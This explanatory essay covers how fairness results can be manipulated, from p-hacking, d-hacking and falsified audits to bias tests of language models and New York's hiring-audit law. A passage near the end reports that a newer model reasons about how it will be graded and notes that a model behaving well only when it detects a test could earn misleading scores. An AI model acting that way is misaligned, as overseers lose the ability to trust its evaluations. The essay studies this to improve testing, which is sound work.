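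Scientists have long had a similar problem. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. Suppose researchers test whether 20 unrelated factors affect blood pressure, and none of them does. The chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the researchers publish only their significant results, readers will think the study found a cause of high blood pressure.

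P-hacking means searching through data and methods until something is statistically significant. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold for each result becomes 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm falls to about 5%.

*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two kinds of selective reporting that resemble p-hacking. In intra-metric fairness hacking, an analyst keeps one metric and varies the groups, for example by reporting the gap for age but not for race. In inter-metric fairness hacking, the analyst keeps the groups and varies the metric. Scientists p-hack to get a significant result, whereas a company usually wants to show that the gap between groups is insignificant, and its opponents want to show that it is significant.

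Meding and Hagendorff first simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no traits and an algorithm that was 75% accurate for everyone. The algorithm had no bias, but some traits showed a gap by chance. At the 5% significance level, one would expect about 50 false alarms. An opponent of the company could report one of those traits, and the company could report a trait with no gap.

The researchers then kept a single trait and made the algorithm's accuracy differ by 70 percentage points between the two groups. Three of the 12 metrics, including demographic parity, still showed no bias. Demographic parity compares only selection rates, so it did not reflect the difference in accuracy. It would also show no bias if a bank approved both groups at the same rate but chose people who would repay in one group and people who would default in the other.

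### A test on medical survey data

Meding and Hagendorff also used real data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which covers Americans' use of health care. They trained a model to predict how much care patients would use, and it was 86.4% accurate on people outside the training data. They then compared the groups defined by each of 134 binary attributes, including race.

These are the gaps between racial groups, in percentage points. Each interval gives the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, and a gap is significant if its interval excludes zero.

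| Metric | Measured gap | Interval for a single test | Interval corrected for 134 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Demographic parity | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

An analyst who tested only race would report a significant equal opportunity gap. An analyst who tested all 134 attributes and corrected for them would report no significant gap, from the same model and the same patients. Correcting for just two tests would have been enough to change the verdict. The error-rate gap also loses significance, while the demographic parity gap keeps it. (Meding and Hagendorff write that the error-rate gap survived the correction, but their own interval includes zero.)

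The correction for multiple comparisons is meant to keep scientists from announcing too many false discoveries, but it can also help a company that wants to find no significant gaps. The company could test dozens of irrelevant attributes along with race, which would widen the intervals until some gaps, such as the one in equal opportunity, were no longer significant. It could then truthfully say that it had followed good statistical practice. But the corrected interval for equal opportunity includes a gap of 33 points, so it gives no reason to believe that the model is fair.

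Changing the metric can reverse the direction of the bias. Of the 12 metrics, four showed bias against white people and eight against Black people. For widowhood, two showed bias against widowed people and ten against everyone else. These counts include gaps too small to distinguish from chance, and several of the metrics overlap, so a majority of metrics doesn't establish which group was treated worse. Still, a dishonest engineer could find a metric to support a claim of bias against either group. Some disagreement of this kind is to be expected, given the incompatibility results.

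### Multiverse analysis

An analyst can also change a score without changing the metric, and may do so by accident. Psychologists developed multiverse analysis to study this problem. Researchers list the choices an analyst could have made, rerun the analysis under every combination, and look at the range of results.

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) applied this method to models that predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance. They tested 61,440 combinations of nine design choices, such as the type of model, whether to group incomes into bands, and whether to leave out race. They scored each model by its equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates between racial groups. Scores range from 0 (no gap) to 1 (the worst possible).

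The fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. They had little relation to accuracy, so a developer could often have chosen a fairer model without losing performance. The most influential choice was how to divide the data between training and testing, which few people would think of as a decision about fairness. It explained 37.5% of the variation in scores, and its interaction with the cut-off explained another 31.3%.

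Simson and colleagues then varied only the evaluation of each model. They compared all the racial groups or pooled the minorities, kept or dropped certain groups, and used all the test data or one of six subsets, such as people in San Francisco. Across the resulting 28 evaluations, the score varied by at least 0.9 for 94.51% of the models. One fairly typical model scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another.

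Pooling groups can hide a large gap between them, much as fairness gerrymandering does. If a model finds 80% of insured white people, 60% of insured people in one minority group and 100% in another of equal size, the pooled minority rate is also 80%.

But the 94.51% figure probably exaggerates how far a reasonable analyst could move the score. The smallest racial category made up about 0.01% of the data. If a group has only one insured person in the test data, its true positive rate must be either 0% or 100%, and that one person can push a metric that takes the largest gap between any two groups to nearly 1. Simson and colleagues also strongly discourage dropping groups, so they would not defend all 28 of their evaluations. The experiment shows that a single score means little unless the analyst reports how many people are in each group and which groups are missing.

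### D-hacking

Developers often train many models and keep the one with the smallest fairness gap. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, warn that this can produce a model that looks fair only on the data used to choose it. They call this discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, and stress that it can be deliberate or accidental.

Researchers trained four kinds of model on mortgage data from Boston, using software meant to reduce the difference in approval rates between men and women. They repeated this for ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. The table compares the average gap with the gap on the division that most favoured logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

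| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on one division |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.08% | 6.74% |
| Decision tree | 10.61% | 12.79% |
| Random forest | 9.47% | 10.92% |
| Support vector machine | 9.01% | 8.40% |

On average, logistic regression had about twice the gap of any other method, but on one division it appeared to be the fairest of the four. A company that reported only that division would be publishing a real test result, and a careless developer who ran only one division could conclude in good faith that logistic regression was the fairest.

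A model can also look fair in one place and not in another. When Black, Gillis and Hall trained and tested logistic regression in Boston's Suffolk County, the gap was 8.69%, but in a more rural area nearby it was 30.63%. In a similar test on income data, the support vector machine had the smallest gap in California, while logistic regression had the smallest in Tennessee.

The bias from picking the model with the smallest measured gap grows with the number of candidates. Suppose every model has a true gap of 10 points, and the test measures each gap with a typical random error of 3 points. The best of ten models will appear to have a gap of about 5.4 points, and the best of 100 a gap of about 2.5. On new data, the chosen model's measured gap will be around 10 again. A developer can avoid this error by choosing the model on one set of data and measuring its gap on another, as long as nobody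 chooses again after seeing the second result.

### Searching for less discriminatory models

The gaps differ only partly by chance. Models with nearly equal accuracy can treat people quite differently, so a search can find one that really is fairer. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, with some effort, a company can almost certainly improve on its first model, although finding the least discriminatory one is hard. In the United States, a company may be liable for discrimination if it refuses an equally effective alternative that does less harm to a protected group.

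*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses the objection that a company's search for a less discriminatory model could go on forever. Its method calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat the best one so far and an upper limit on the expected improvement if it does, then multiplies the two. The company may stop when the product is too small to justify the cost of training another model.

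For example, suppose a company has trained 61 models and accepts a 5% risk that its limit is wrong. Under their simplest formula, the chance that the next model will be better is at most about 11%. If the best gap so far is 5 points, another model can reduce it by at most 5 points, so the expected gain is at most 0.11 × 5, or just over half a point.

In tests on credit, employment and housing data, gains were much smaller than such limits allow. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. Most lenders can therefore afford a reasonable search of this kind.

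The method covers only repeated runs of one training procedure. Better data or different variables might achieve more than another thousand runs. The method puts an upper limit on what further searching could gain, but it doesn't measure how fair the chosen model is, so that model still needs a test on new data.

### Evidence that companies do this

These experiments show that people can manipulate fairness results using ordinary data and software, but they don't measure how often people do. Meding and Hagendorff call the COMPAS dispute arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but say they can't accuse either ProPublica or Northpointe of doing it intentionally. Each side could give a principled reason for its choice of metric.

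*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) gives the best view inside companies. It draws on interviews with 35 people who work in or around American lending, including engineers, lawyers and regulators. Lenders covered by the law always had teams that tested for discrimination, but their methods varied widely. Some compared approval rates. One institution compared predicted default rates with each group's past default rates, and considered a model low-risk if it did not make the disparity worse. An interviewee complained that regulators had given "no concrete, crispy, guidance."

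Firms' methods of searching for fairer models varied just as much. Most interviewees described removing one variable at a time and retraining, while a few firms compared thousands of models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. Firms nearly always decided case by case how much performance to give up for fairness. Some modellers refused to give up any, and one interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

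One lender limited how many times its modellers could run an automatic bias test because it feared they could use repeated tests to work out applicants' race and ethnicity, which they were not supposed to know. The limit would also restrict d-hacking.

The interviews show that lenders have a great deal of discretion but not how many abuse it, and people who were hiding discrimination would have had little reason to take part. If companies often chose favourable analyses, their published impact ratios might cluster just above 0.8, a common threshold in American employment law. However, honest companies that repaired their systems until they passed would produce the same cluster. An investigator would need a record of each company's unpublished tests to tell the two apart.

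### Detecting falsified audits

A dishonest organisation can also falsify the data or explanations it gives an auditor so that an unfair system passes. Researchers call this fairwashing. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who relies on a single source cannot detect it. A second, trusted source makes detection possible, and its quality determines how much the auditor can detect.

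*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies audits that use a set of cases for which the auditor already knows the right answers. If the system gets these cases wrong more often than a competent model should, the auditor has reason to suspect that its answers are not genuine. The auditor must keep the cases secret, because they offer no protection if the company knows about them.

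The experiments tested this method on employment records and photographs of celebrities, with audits of 100 to 5,000 cases. Without effective detection, a company could hide a gap of 10 to 20 points. When the task was to recognise a smile, larger audits reduced the gap that a company could hide to almost nothing. In the other three tests, a company could still hide some of the gap even in the largest audits.

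Smiles are easy to recognise, so an unmanipulated model makes few mistakes and an auditor can notice extra ones. On a harder task, the auditor has to tolerate more errors, and false answers can pass as ordinary mistakes. This is a problem for auditing the models that courts and lenders use, since nobody can predict crime or default as reliably as a model can recognise a smile.

Another check is whether the sample a company submits resembles its full records. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, applied seven statistical tests to manipulated samples from seven datasets. The original datasets all had impact ratios below 0.8. Some manipulated samples from three of the datasets could reach 0.8 and pass all seven tests, but none from the other four could.

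Two of those three datasets started fairly close to the threshold, at 0.67 and 0.69, so a small change was enough. The third, on bank fraud, had a true impact ratio of 0.35. A sample of a tenth of its records could have a perfect ratio of 1 and go undetected, and a sample of a fifth could still reach 0.80. Only about 1% of the dataset had positive outcomes, so a few records had a large effect on the ratio.

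Some tests caught manipulation that others missed, so Lafargue and colleagues recommend combining them and requiring large samples. But the tests need access to the company's full records, and a regulator with that access could compute the impact ratio directly. The tests are mainly useful for establishing whether the company submitted an honest sample. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) similarly shows that more audit resources reduce the room for manipulation but do not eliminate it.

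These studies assume that someone is determined to cheat, but there is little real-world evidence of this. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite two research projects with Meta as examples of discrepancies. In one, scientists found inconsistencies in data the company had shared. In the other, critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study. Mistakes or routine changes can also cause such discrepancies, so neither case proves that Meta intended to deceive.

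### Which safeguards work

If a company must fix its groups, metric, cut-off and test data before seeing any results, it can't choose among them afterwards. In the health insurance experiment, this would leave each model with one score instead of 28. Black, Gillis and Hall suggest that companies register their plans in advance, as many medical researchers do. But medical researchers can register a trial before the data exist. A lender usually has its data already, so it could run the tests privately and then register the ones it had passed.

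Advance registration also does not determine who chooses the metric. A lender whose scores are calibrated, but whose customer groups have unequal base rates, would rather register calibration than equalized odds. Asking the public may not settle the choice. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants who assessed a system's fairness selected counterfactual fairness 31 times, a definition of their own 28 times and equal opportunity 20 times. At least 20 participants used more than one metric.

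Confidence intervals show when a result depends on a few people, and Meding and Hagendorff recommend always reporting them. In 2023 they knew of no standard fairness software that calculated them by default. How well this safeguard works depends on who has the burden of proof. If a company passes unless someone can prove a gap, it benefits from a small sample with wide intervals. Black, Gillis and Hall note that American courts have long expected people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity isn't due to chance, and argue that companies claiming to be fair should face comparable scrutiny. A regulator could require the whole interval for a gap to lie within, say, 5 points of zero. None of the three racial gaps in the medical data would pass, with or without the correction.

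Reporting every analysis would reveal a choice that an interval can't, and it need not take much computation. Simson and colleagues found that a random 1% of their combinations, about 600 models, identified the most influential decisions almost as well as the full set. But someone still has to summarise hundreds of results, and *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) finds no consensus on how to do so. A company could therefore disclose everything and still choose a flattering summary. *FairTree* (2026), which presents an auditing tool of the same name, warns that people could report even that tool's results selectively. Outsiders also have no easy way to know whether a company's list of analyses is complete.

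Letting the auditor choose the sample addresses several of these problems. The company can't pick a favourable county or division of the data, and it gains little from trying hundreds of models on its own records, because the chosen model has to perform well on people the company did not select. Black, Gillis and Hall propose that regulators test models on a confidential, hypothetical population, much as they test banks against hypothetical financial crises. The regulator would still have to decide which groups and metric to use, and would need to replace the test population regularly, because developers who receive repeated scores can gradually fit their models even to data they never see.

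## Bias tests of language models and behaviour in realistic use

A regulator can build a test population for a lending model because the model has a known purpose. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no fixed purpose. People use the same model to screen job applicants, write bedtime stories and learn how to roast coffee. The model therefore has no single target variable, and nobody can list the people it will affect.

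All three complaints are harder to answer for language models. Nobody can judge the ethics of a task before knowing what a user will ask for. Anyone who wants a flattering result can choose among prompts and kinds of answer, as well as among groups and metrics. The effects depend on what users do with the answers, which the developer may never learn. Researchers mainly use three kinds of test: questions that invite a stereotype, pairs of prompts that differ only in a name or pronoun, and simulated decisions such as hiring.

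### Questions that invite a stereotype

In the StereoSet question set, a model chooses "soft", "determined" or "fish" to complete a sentence about how girls differ from boys. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) includes questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, such as whether an unnamed girl or boy is better at maths. Lum, Anthis and colleagues note in *Bias in Language Models* (2025) that Google and Anthropic both tested models on BBQ and described lower scores as an improvement.

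*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) describes a bias score for questions whose text gives too little information, where the only correct answer is "unknown". Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 such questions, gives the stereotyped answer to 8 and the opposite answer to 2. Its 10 guesses lean towards the stereotype by (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. Multiplying this by the 10% of questions on which it guessed gives a bias score of 0.06. A model that guessed every time, with 53 stereotyped answers and 47 opposite ones, would also score 0.06, but its accuracy would be 0% instead of 90%.

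A model that always answers "unknown" gets a perfect score on bias-test questions that are unanswerable. "Unknown" is the right answer to those questions, but a recruiter who asks for a shortlist needs the model to choose candidates. *CogBias* (2026) found almost no stereotyping on social questions but high refusal rates, so a low bias score may be a poor guide to what a model does when it has to choose.

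The question sets used to test language models for bias mostly do not use the fairness definitions developed for classifiers, because nobody in the questions receives or loses anything. Paired prompts differ only in a name or pronoun, so they keep part of counterfactual fairness but leave out its causal model.

Simulated hiring experiments usually test demographic parity. Both groups have identical résumés, so different base rates can't explain a gap in interview rates. This makes a gap much stronger evidence of unequal treatment than it was in Broward County. But equal opportunity and predictive parity can't be computed, because the applicants are fictional and nobody knows which of them would have done the job well.

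### Short tests and longer writing

If short tests measured a general tendency, a model that did well on them should also write less stereotyped stories. Lum and colleagues tested this for gender stereotypes about occupations. Their short test gives a model a phrase such as "accountant is" and measures the probability that the next word is a male word, such as "he", or a female one, such as "her". They also had models write bedtime stories about children who grow up to have a given job, profiles of imaginary users for product designers, and paragraphs for people learning English. They made each request at least 30 times for each of 40 occupations and counted the pronouns.

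They computed three metrics. Neutrality is the average size of the gap between the male and female shares, whichever is larger. Skew is the average male share minus the female share. Stereotype is the share of characters whose gender matches the majority in that job, minus the share whose gender doesn't. Half of the occupations are mostly male and half mostly female, so three imaginary models would score as follows:

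| Characters in the model's stories | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women equally often in every job | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the majority gender for the job | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always women | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The developer of the third model could truthfully report no stereotyping. Lum and colleagues also count the model with the lowest skew as the least biased, even when that skew is negative, so the third model would score as less biased than the balanced one.

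Seven models took both the short test and the writing tests. Across the three metrics and three kinds of writing, the correlation between the models' rankings on the two types of test averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The middle-sized of three Llama 2 models scored as the least biased on the short test, but it did so in only three of the nine writing comparisons, as many as expected by chance.

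Results for one kind of writing didn't predict results for another well either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. A bias test that uses bedtime stories may therefore be a poor guide to bias in the language exercises a model writes.

The study gives no reason to trust the short test, but it can't rule out a moderate relationship, because with only seven models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. The study also covers only gender and occupation, in models now several generations old.

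OpenAI uses a more realistic paired test in its 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6. A user gives a typically male or female name and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. GPT-4o grades any difference between the responses for harmful stereotypes. OpenAI chose more than 600 prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had shown a lot of bias. These prompts are about ten times harder than normal ones, so OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate bias in ordinary use.

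That adjustment may not suit a newer model. Prompts chosen because GPT-4o-mini failed on them can miss the newer model's weaknesses and may make it look better than it is.

### Explicit and implicit bias

A model can reject a stereotype when asked about it and still reproduce it in another task. Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to study a similar pattern in people. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words and faces into paired categories. Many people sort faster when the pairing matches a stereotype, even if they sincerely reject that stereotype.

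*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) adapted this test by replacing pictures with words. A model might have to match each word in a list, such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen", with the name John or Sara. *Could you be wrong* (2025) summarises the study as finding that most current models that passed explicit bias tests still made racist and sexist associations.

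The meaning of those associations is less clear. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes a long debate over what the human test measures, and describes evidence that such associations can arise from patterns in ordinary text. The association test also requires a model to match every word with a name, whereas BBQ rewards it for declining to guess. The same model could therefore pass one test and fail the other without behaving inconsistently.

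The associations matter more if they carry over into decisions. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that models which passed explicit tests have also made stereotyped choices between two candidates. But in most recent hiring simulations the bias favours women and Black applicants, so someone who had seen only the word associations would probably have predicted the wrong direction.

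### Simulated hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés with names changed to suggest different races and genders, and asked which applicants to interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect and alter.

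Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the commercial models explained their reasoning first, but returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every gap favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

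The gap persisted after the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's description, so that language alone does not explain the gap. The top-10% rule may have an effect because a small preference matters only for applicants near the cut-off. If a lenient prompt lets nearly everyone through, few applicants are close enough for the preference to change the decision.

An auditor would not have found the bias by reading the models' explanations one by one. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and neither race nor gender appeared in its reasoning for any of them.

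Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, provide the best evidence on newer models. They tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in having a typically Black or white name, and 13 of the models on 48,048 pairs that differed in gender. These are some of the gaps in the share of applicants the models would call back, in percentage points:

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
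|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white and male applicants. No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured either group, so the older pattern does not describe current models. Most of these later models favoured Black or female applicants, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap on race or gender. The panel has only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation as a whole.

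A model with a small average gap can also make many unequal decisions. Llama-3.1-8B had a racial gap of 3 points but decided differently for the two applicants in 3,643 pairs (15%). Most of these differences cancelled out in the average because some favoured the Black applicant and others the white one, but that does not help an applicant who was rejected because of a name.

The result of a bias test also depends on what researchers ask for. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying gender and six racial or ethnic groups. All five models, including GPT-4o-mini from 2024, estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 3%. But the male and female versions also had different descriptions, so a man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager". In a follow-up with identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised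 the estimate in three of four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it described a senior expert.

A company could test a language model on callbacks and find no preference for men, while a critic who tested the same model on salaries found one, and both could be right. *BiAxisBias* (2026) argues that a bias score depends on the test as well as the model, and treats a single prompt as one observation.

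Other recent tests found large differences between models. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), the model Nemotron gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic male names and 85 with South Asian female names. Nemotron's scores had 29 significant gaps between groups, while those of Minimax, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS had none. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a preference for women in all five models tested on Japanese résumés, and instructing the models to be fair did not remove it.

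GPT-5.4-mini's good result may likewise not hold when a real employer uses the model. Gao and colleagues used one short prompt and turned off the model's reasoning. They didn't add a description of company culture or a top-10% rule, the details that had produced bias in Karvonen and Marks's experiments.

### Whether a general-purpose model can be fair

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that better tests won't solve the underlying problem. They review the main definitions of fairness and conclude that each either is impractical for a general-purpose model or has no clear meaning.

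The simplest definition of fairness requires that a system not be given people's protected traits. A lender can delete the gender column from its data, but a language model is trained on text that mentions such traits throughout. Anthis and colleagues give the example of Alice, who grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Deleting her origin would also delete the hint that she went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese.

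Group definitions of fairness must be applied to a specific population, because gaps between groups can vary from place to place, as they did in the Boston mortgage tests. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no nontrivial model can be fair on every population. Individual fairness would need a measure of similarity that worked for job applicants, patients and poets, and counterfactual fairness would need a causal model of each situation.

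Combining fair systems doesn't guarantee a fair result either. Suppose an employer has 100 male and 100 female applicants and hires only those who pass two tests. On each test, 50 men and 50 women pass. If the same 50 men pass both tests, but the 50 women who pass the first all fail the second, the employer hires 50 men and no women.

The usual tests don't consider some of the people affected, such as those who run websites. A search engine can be fair to websites by giving them equal chances to appear. If a chatbot instead explains how to roast coffee using what it learned from those sites, it may send no visitors to any of them, which still counts as equal exposure.

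An obvious reply is that a model needs to be fair in each particular use, not in general. An employer, for example, needs it to be fair to job applicants, and for that use someone can specify a population, a decision and a metric. Anthis and colleagues largely agree, and recommend testing particular uses with the people affected. They also acknowledge that they didn't develop their argument mathematically and that new definitions might avoid the problems they describe.

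Karvonen and Marks show how much easier the narrower goal can be. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. They averaged the activations for prompts about white and Black people, and used the difference to find a direction, u, that tracks race. They then moved each activation, v, to the midpoint, b, along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

If the white average along this direction were 3 and the Black average 1, every activation would move to 2. They did the same for gender. The gaps in interview rates usually dropped below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced bias when a résumé had no name but mentioned a historically Black college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

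A hospital might not want the same edit, because sex can be relevant to a diagnosis. An employer with access to the model's internal workings can apply the edit only for hiring. Customers who can only send prompts to a commercial model must rely on its developer, so developers are still responsible even if each use is tested.

### Why a good score can mislead

A developer could game a benchmark by training a model on its questions. That would be a form of fairness hacking, but none of these experiments showed a developer doing it.

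Training can also fit a model to a test by accident. Developers train models to avoid overt prejudice, so a model asked whether men make better leaders may reject the premise, as *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) illustrates. A model with this habit will also score well on BBQ, even if its developer never thought about the benchmark. Karvonen and Marks's results look like an example, since the models behaved well on simple prompts like those in earlier studies and worse on more realistic ones.

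In other cases, the test never measured what it was meant to measure. The probability that a model assigns to "he" after "accountant is" may have little to do with the gender of the characters in a bedtime story it writes. If so, an honest developer who improved that score would be wasting effort.

Researchers could separate these explanations by writing new questions and testing older models. A model that had memorised the old questions would do worse on new ones in the same style, while a model trained to avoid obvious stereotypes would do worse only when the format changed. If scores failed to predict realistic behaviour even in models built before the benchmark existed, the test itself would be flawed.

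Newer models can recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, reasoned about how it would be graded more often than its predecessor on a set of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. Such reasoning was very rare in simulations of ordinary use. OpenAI says that such alignment tests can be treated like tests whose questions the model saw in training. Its figures don't measure how often this affects bias tests, but a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could get a good score without anyone at the company intending to cheat.

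### Testing a use without questioning it

Tying a test to a use makes researchers say who might be harmed and how. Lum and colleagues chose bedtime stories because stereotypes in the stories might influence which jobs children think are open to them. The test phrase "accountant is" has no such link to a possible harm. But Lum and colleagues counted pronouns and did not study children, and they say measuring real effects will require research with people.

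Hiring simulations rest on the assumption that a language model should screen applicants. A model that chose applicants at random would pass these bias tests. Removing an 11-point racial gap would not stop a model from rejecting applicants of any race for no good reason.

A use-specific test could examine the task itself if it compared using the model with not using it. Gao and colleagues offer part of that comparison. In a field experiment with 108 large American companies, employers contacted applicants with typically white names 1.6 points more often than equally qualified applicants with typically Black names. GPT-5.4-mini's gap was smaller, at 0.14 points in favour of typically Black names. An employer would still need to know whether the people it selects do the job as well as those a human recruiter would have chosen, and applicants might still object to having a machine decide. Anthis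 and colleagues want affected people to help design the tests, but this would address that objection only if those people could also reject the use of the model.

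## Legally required bias audits, and laws that judge the use itself

Governments have tried two ways to regulate software that makes decisions about people. New York City requires employers to publish the results of a bias test, whatever they are. The test uses the impact ratio, a measure American employers knew long before anyone screened applicants with machine learning. The European Union bans some uses of the software and sets requirements for others.

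### The impact ratio and the four-fifths guideline

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the impact ratio with a job that has 100 male and 100 female applicants. A tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the women's impact ratio is their selection rate of 40% divided by the men's 50%, or 0.8.

That ratio just meets the four-fifths threshold in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which American federal agencies adopted in 1978. Agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of "adverse impact", so a tool that advanced 39 women would attract suspicion. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called the figure "merely a rule of thumb".

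The ratio doesn't account for how many people applied. If men and women were equally likely to advance, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 16% of the time with 100 applicants of each sex, but less than once in 100,000 times with 1,000 of each. Suppose a large employer advances 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women. Its ratio of 0.9 looks acceptable, but 500 fewer women advance, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on only a few people.

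### How the pool and the cut-off change the ratio

Recruiting more widely can make an employer look worse. Suppose the employer in the first example advertises to more women, and 100 more apply, of whom 20 advance. The employer now advances 60 women instead of 40, but their selection rate drops to 30% and their impact ratio to 0.6. The guidelines therefore make an exception for special recruiting programs.

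Combining employers' data can hide discrimination. Suppose one employer advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, and another that uses the same software does the reverse. Separately, each has an impact ratio of 0.5 for one sex. Together they advance 75 of 200 men and 75 of 200 women, a perfect ratio of 1.

Combining the results for different jobs can create a gap between men and women that exists in neither job. Suppose a company advances 80% of applicants for engineering jobs and 20% of applicants for marketing jobs, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women apply for engineering, and the rest apply for marketing, the company advances 68 men and 32 women. The women's selection rate is then 0.47 times the men's.

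The cut-off can matter even more. Here a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and the employer chooses how many to advance:

| Who advances | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 20 applicants | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Everyone above the median score | 52 | 48 | 0.92 |
| Everyone except the bottom 20 | 96 | 84 | 0.88 |

In the last row, the tool rejects four times as many women as men, but the ratio is well above 0.8. New York's law requires auditors of scoring tools to use the median. An employer with this tool would therefore publish a ratio of 0.92 even if it interviewed only the top 20 applicants.

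### Why 0.8 is not the legal test

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two kinds of job discrimination, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins explains. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, and it can be unlawful without proof of intent.

A gap in selection rates is not enough to decide a disparate-impact case. The employer can reply that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The challenger can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt. A strength test for firefighters might therefore be lawful with an impact ratio of 0.5, while a test unrelated to the job might be unlawful with a ratio of 0.85. An employer that rejects even one woman because of her sex breaks the law, whatever its impact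 ratio.

A good overall ratio doesn't excuse a bad ratio at one step of the selection process, either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates. The Supreme Court held that these final promotion rates were no defence, because the law protects the individuals whom the test had excluded.

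Employers also have fewer ways to raise a low ratio than the research on lending might suggest, because federal law has forbidden them since 1991 to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race or sex. An employer that wants a higher ratio has to change the test for everybody.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers "automated employment decision tools" used in hiring and promotion. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, and they must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The audit reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so it would show if a tool selected only Black men and white women.

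The law sets no minimum impact ratio. Under this law, an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied and may keep using the tool.

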